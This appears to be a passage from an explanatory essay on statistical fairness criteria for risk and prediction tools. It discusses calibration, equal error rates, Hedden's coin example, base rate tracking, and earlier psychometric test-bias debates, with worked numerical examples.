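Filbert, a student in Section 2, deserved an A but got a B. He complains that an A student in his section was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as one in Section 1. Long replies that a B is wrong 20 percent of the time in either section, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1. If a higher false positive rate gives people no reason to prefer being in another group, they have no complaint based on it, and if nobody has such a complaint, the higher rate isn't unfair.

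Long strengthens the point by supposing that the professor had graded Section 1 more harshly, giving 12 Bs of which three were wrong. Section 1's FPR would be 15 percent, still well below Section 2's, but 25 percent of its Bs would now be wrong. On Long's view, Filbert should then prefer Section 2 despite its higher FPR.

The example's figures imply that an A is right 90 percent of the time in Section 1 and 60 percent in Section 2, so the grades satisfy predictive parity but not conditional use accuracy equality. Whether Filbert has a good complaint also depends on why the FPRs differ. If the professor ignores sections and the papers that deserve an A are closer to the border in Section 2, Filbert's paper would get a B in either section, and Long is right. But if the professor expects weaker papers from Section 2 and reads them more harshly, the same paper might have got an A in Section 1.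 Filbert then has a good complaint, even though a B is equally reliable in both sections.

Long also argues that equal FPRs can require the wrong policy. Suppose a program gives cash to people at high risk of rearrest. A false positive is someone who gets money without needing it, and Black defendants would have a higher rate of these. To equalize the rates, the program would have to refuse some Black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk.

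Long thinks cases without uncertainty give rise to the intuition that people who won't reoffend should all face the same chance of detention. For example, if 150 people are known to be short enough for a caving trip with 120 places, a fair lottery gives each of them a 20 percent chance of missing out, whatever their sex. A court, however, doesn't know who will reoffend. If base rates differ and the score is calibrated, the court can equalize the chance of detention for people who won't reoffend only by applying different thresholds to people with the same estimated risk.

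### A defense of equal error rates

The philosopher David Gray Grant defends equal error rates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grant argues that disadvantaged people often lack the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighborhood, for instance, predicts both reoffending and default. A poor person who would repay a loan therefore has trouble proving it, a problem Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness". Grant and others also judge a tool together with how it is used, so they can agree with Long that extra false positives are not unjust when they bring people help.

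This suggests an answer to the argument about Filbert. Filbert's paper would be the same in either section, but a person's record might differ if he were of another race. If police had watched his neighborhood less closely, he might have fewer arrests and a lower score. A Black defendant who will not reoffend could then have a reason to wish he belonged to the group with the lower FPR, which Long denies. That reason would be strongest where the score relies on arrests that reflect policing more than conduct, and weak where it relies on serious offenses the person committed.

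The remaining disagreement is partly about what justifies detention. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who share the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects, whatever their race or sex. If future conduct justifies detention, people who will not reoffend should be equally likely to avoid it, which means equal false positive rates. If estimated risk justifies detention, people with equal risk should have equal prospects, which means one risk threshold for all groups. The second view relies only on what a court can know, but it assumes that estimated risk is a good enough reason to lock someone up. Long doubts that it usually is, and thinks it plausible that most pretrial detention should end.

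Long also accepts that a high false positive rate can cause indirect harm. When a community loses many harmless people to detention, each further detention may hurt the community more. That would justify a higher threshold for its members, so the two sides could sometimes recommend the same policy for different reasons.

### Hedden's coins

Hedden goes further than Long in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*. He argues that no statistical criterion is necessary for fairness, except perhaps calibration within groups, and that even a perfectly fair tool can have unequal PPVs across groups.

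In Hedden's example, each person is randomly given a coin and then randomly assigned to one of two rooms. Every coin is labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. The tool reads the label, uses that chance as the person's score, and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

| Measure | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with 0.75, 8 with 0.125 | 10 with 0.6, 10 with 0.4 |
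| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| NPV | 88% | 60% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Error ratio | 3 | 1 |
| Correct predictions | 80% | 60% |
| Average score, heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

No one could predict the coins better than the tool does, and it ignores which room a coin is in. Yet it violates every criterion in the table that compares predictions across rooms, even with equal base rates. This happens because Room A has clear cases and Room B has close ones, so the tool makes more mistakes in B, an effect called infra-marginality. Only calibration holds, since 75 percent of coins labeled 0.75 land heads in either room.

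The example is strong evidence against the claim that fairness always requires equal PPVs. It supports calibration less directly, since a criterion can pass one test without being necessary for fairness. Hedden argues for calibration on the familiar ground that a score should have the same value as evidence in every group.

Even that argument can conflict with the appealing idea that a tool should not use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in Room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in Room B has a 30 percent chance. The only calibrated scores are 0.1 for everyone in A and 0.3 for everyone in B, so the tool has to use the room. Hedden would rather let the tool use group membership than give up calibration, but admits that this might instead be a case where some unfairness is unavoidable.

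### Are people different from coins?

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that the example differs from most real predictions, because we can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it many times. A tool that predicts what a defendant will do has to use what other people did, since we can't release the same defendant many times.

Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. An insurer that sets a driver's premium from her own record judges her on her own conduct, while one that uses the accidents of other people her age charges her for what they did. They regard the second practice as wrong unless something outweighs it, such as a large benefit to society. They suggest that the benefit may justify the practice only if its mistakes harm different groups in proportion, and that a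 criterion such as equalized odds might ensure this.

This leaves room for a group criterion but doesn't establish one, and Viganò and colleagues do not claim to know which criterion would be right. Hedden's second version of the example also weakens their reply. In it, a calibrated tool predicts whether real people will reoffend, and those people are randomly assigned to two rooms. Even if the tool relies on other people's data, it doesn't treat anyone unfairly because of their room, yet its PPVs and error rates can differ between the rooms.

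A reply based on social causes is harder to answer. As Hedden acknowledges, rooms have no history of oppression and don't affect how coins land, while race influences both how people behave and what their records contain. A criterion could therefore matter for race even if it doesn't matter for random groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone (2023) take this approach. On their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. If group B is disadvantaged, they would reject the neighborhood score above, since asking about income makes predictions more accurate for both groups. But their test requires better predictions where possible, not equal PPVs or equal error rates.

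### Which groups should a score mean the same for?

Everyone belongs to many groups, and a score can be calibrated for some of them but not others. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that this undermines the usual case for calibration.

Suppose a tool gives a score of 0.5 to 100 Black women, 100 Black men, 100 white women and 100 white men. Police later arrest 30 of the Black women, 70 of the Black men, 70 of the white women and 30 of the white men. Half of each race and half of each sex are arrested, so the score is calibrated by race and by sex. But it overstates the risk for Black women, whose arrest rate is only 30%.

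Checking each combination of race and sex would catch this case, but there are always further groups. Only a perfect tool can be calibrated for all of them, because we can always define a group that contains just the people it gets wrong. The underlying difficulty is that a person's probability seems to depend on which group we compare them with, and the statistics don't determine which group is right. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hu thinks it affects any group criterion used to show fairness to individuals, which includes predictive parity.

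*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026), a work on the philosophy of probability, denies that this is a real problem. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so we can choose a method calibrated on the sets that interest us. An auditor could reasonably choose race and sex because of the history of discrimination, but that is a moral reason for caring about those groups. It doesn't show that a score calibrated by race gives the right probability for a particular Black woman, so Hu's objection to the "same meaning" argument still stands.

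### Eva's base rate tracking

The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposed another criterion in 2022. As *Reevaluating COMPAS* explains, Eva argues that calibration in the looser sense, where equal scores go with equal rates of the outcome, is not sufficient for fairness. Scores should also satisfy base rate tracking, which Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, define as follows:

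average score in A − base rate in A = average score in B − base rate in B

A tool can have equal PPV and NPV in two groups and still fail base rate tracking. Suppose police will arrest half of the 100 people in each of two groups, A and B. A worthless tool gives a score of 0.9 to 90 people in A and 10 in B, and 0.1 to everyone else. Half of the people with each score are later arrested, in both groups. With a threshold of 0.5, the PPV and NPV are therefore 50 percent in both groups, but the tool flags 90 percent of A and 10 percent of B. The average score is 0.82 in A and 0.18 in B although the base rates are equal, so the tool fails base rate tracking.

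Strict calibration would also rule this tool out, because a score of 0.9 would have to mean a 90 percent chance of arrest. Stewart and colleagues prove that strict calibration implies base rate tracking, since it makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. Hedden's coin example is therefore not a counterexample to Eva's criterion either. Base rate tracking does not imply strict calibration, however. If the base rates are 2/3 and 1/3 and everyone in the two groups gets scores of 5/6 and 1/2 respectively, both averages are too high by 1/6. This violates strict calibration but satisfies base rate tracking, because the averages still differ by as much as the base rates do.

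The new criterion, base rate tracking, still conflicts with equal error rates. Stewart and colleagues show that when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, a score that satisfies it can't also have equal averages across groups both among people who have the outcome and among people who don't. They found the same conflict for a version that compares ratios instead of differences.

Base rate tracking has its own weakness because it depends only on average scores. Shuffling scores within a group leaves the group's average unchanged, so a tool could meet the criterion while giving its highest scores to the safest people. Eva argues in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition* that the criterion is closely related to the idea that similar individuals should be treated similarly, but group averages alone do not ensure similar treatment.

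The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions the intuition behind predictive parity, that treating two groups as equally risky is unfair if one is riskier. Airports screen everyone's bags although passengers pose different risks, and many people consider this fairer than singling some out. The comparison works best for burdens small enough to impose on everyone, which jail is not.

### The earlier debate about tests

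Psychologists had already proposed many of these criteria for college admission and hiring. In 1968, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if it consistently predicted lower grades than the group's members later earned. She compared Black and white students at three colleges and found little evidence of such bias. At one college, the test predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Flores and colleagues later applied essentially Cleary's standard to COMPAS.

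Others thought that a test could predict accurately and still lead to unfair selection. In 1971, Robert Thorndike proposed that each group's share of places should be in proportion to its share of the people who would succeed. Hedden credits this criterion to a 2017 paper. Also in 1971, Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass proposed that the last person admitted from each group should have the same chance of success. In 1973, Nancy Cole proposed that people who would succeed should have the same chance of selection in every group. This criterion is now called equal opportunity.

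These rules give very different results in the first lending example, where 100 of 200 people in A and 76 of 200 in B would repay. Suppose the lender approves the 100 people in A with scores of 0.6 or more and uses each rule to decide how many to approve in B.

| Rule | What is equal across groups | Approved in B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity | PPV | 20 |
| Einhorn and Bass | Chance of repayment at the threshold | 50 |
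| Thorndike | Selection rate divided by base rate | 76 |
| Cole | TPR | 103 |

Of the four definitions, predictive parity is the strictest toward group B. By 1976, John Hunter and Frank Schmidt had noticed the conflict between definitions that became famous forty years later. Long quotes their remark that two of them, roughly calibration and equal false positive rates, "almost invariably conflict".

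In the same year, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick raised a different objection, which also applies to predictive parity. Several of the rules cover only successful or selected applicants, and an equally plausible rule for unsuccessful or rejected applicants can give a different answer. In the lending example, equal PPVs require approving 20 people in B, while equal NPVs require approving about 47. Equal approval rates among people who would repay require approving 103, while equal approval rates among people who would default require approving about 82. Einhorn and Bass's rule avoids this problem because equalizing the chance of repayment at the threshold also equalizes the chance of default.

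Petersen and Novick concluded that a selector should start by assigning a value to each of four outcomes: accepting someone who succeeds, accepting someone who fails, rejecting someone who would have succeeded, and rejecting someone who would have failed. The best threshold follows from these values, which can differ between groups. Long uses the same method for detention. People who use this method can still disagree about the values, for instance about whether rejecting a capable applicant is worse when colleges have long excluded that applicant's group.
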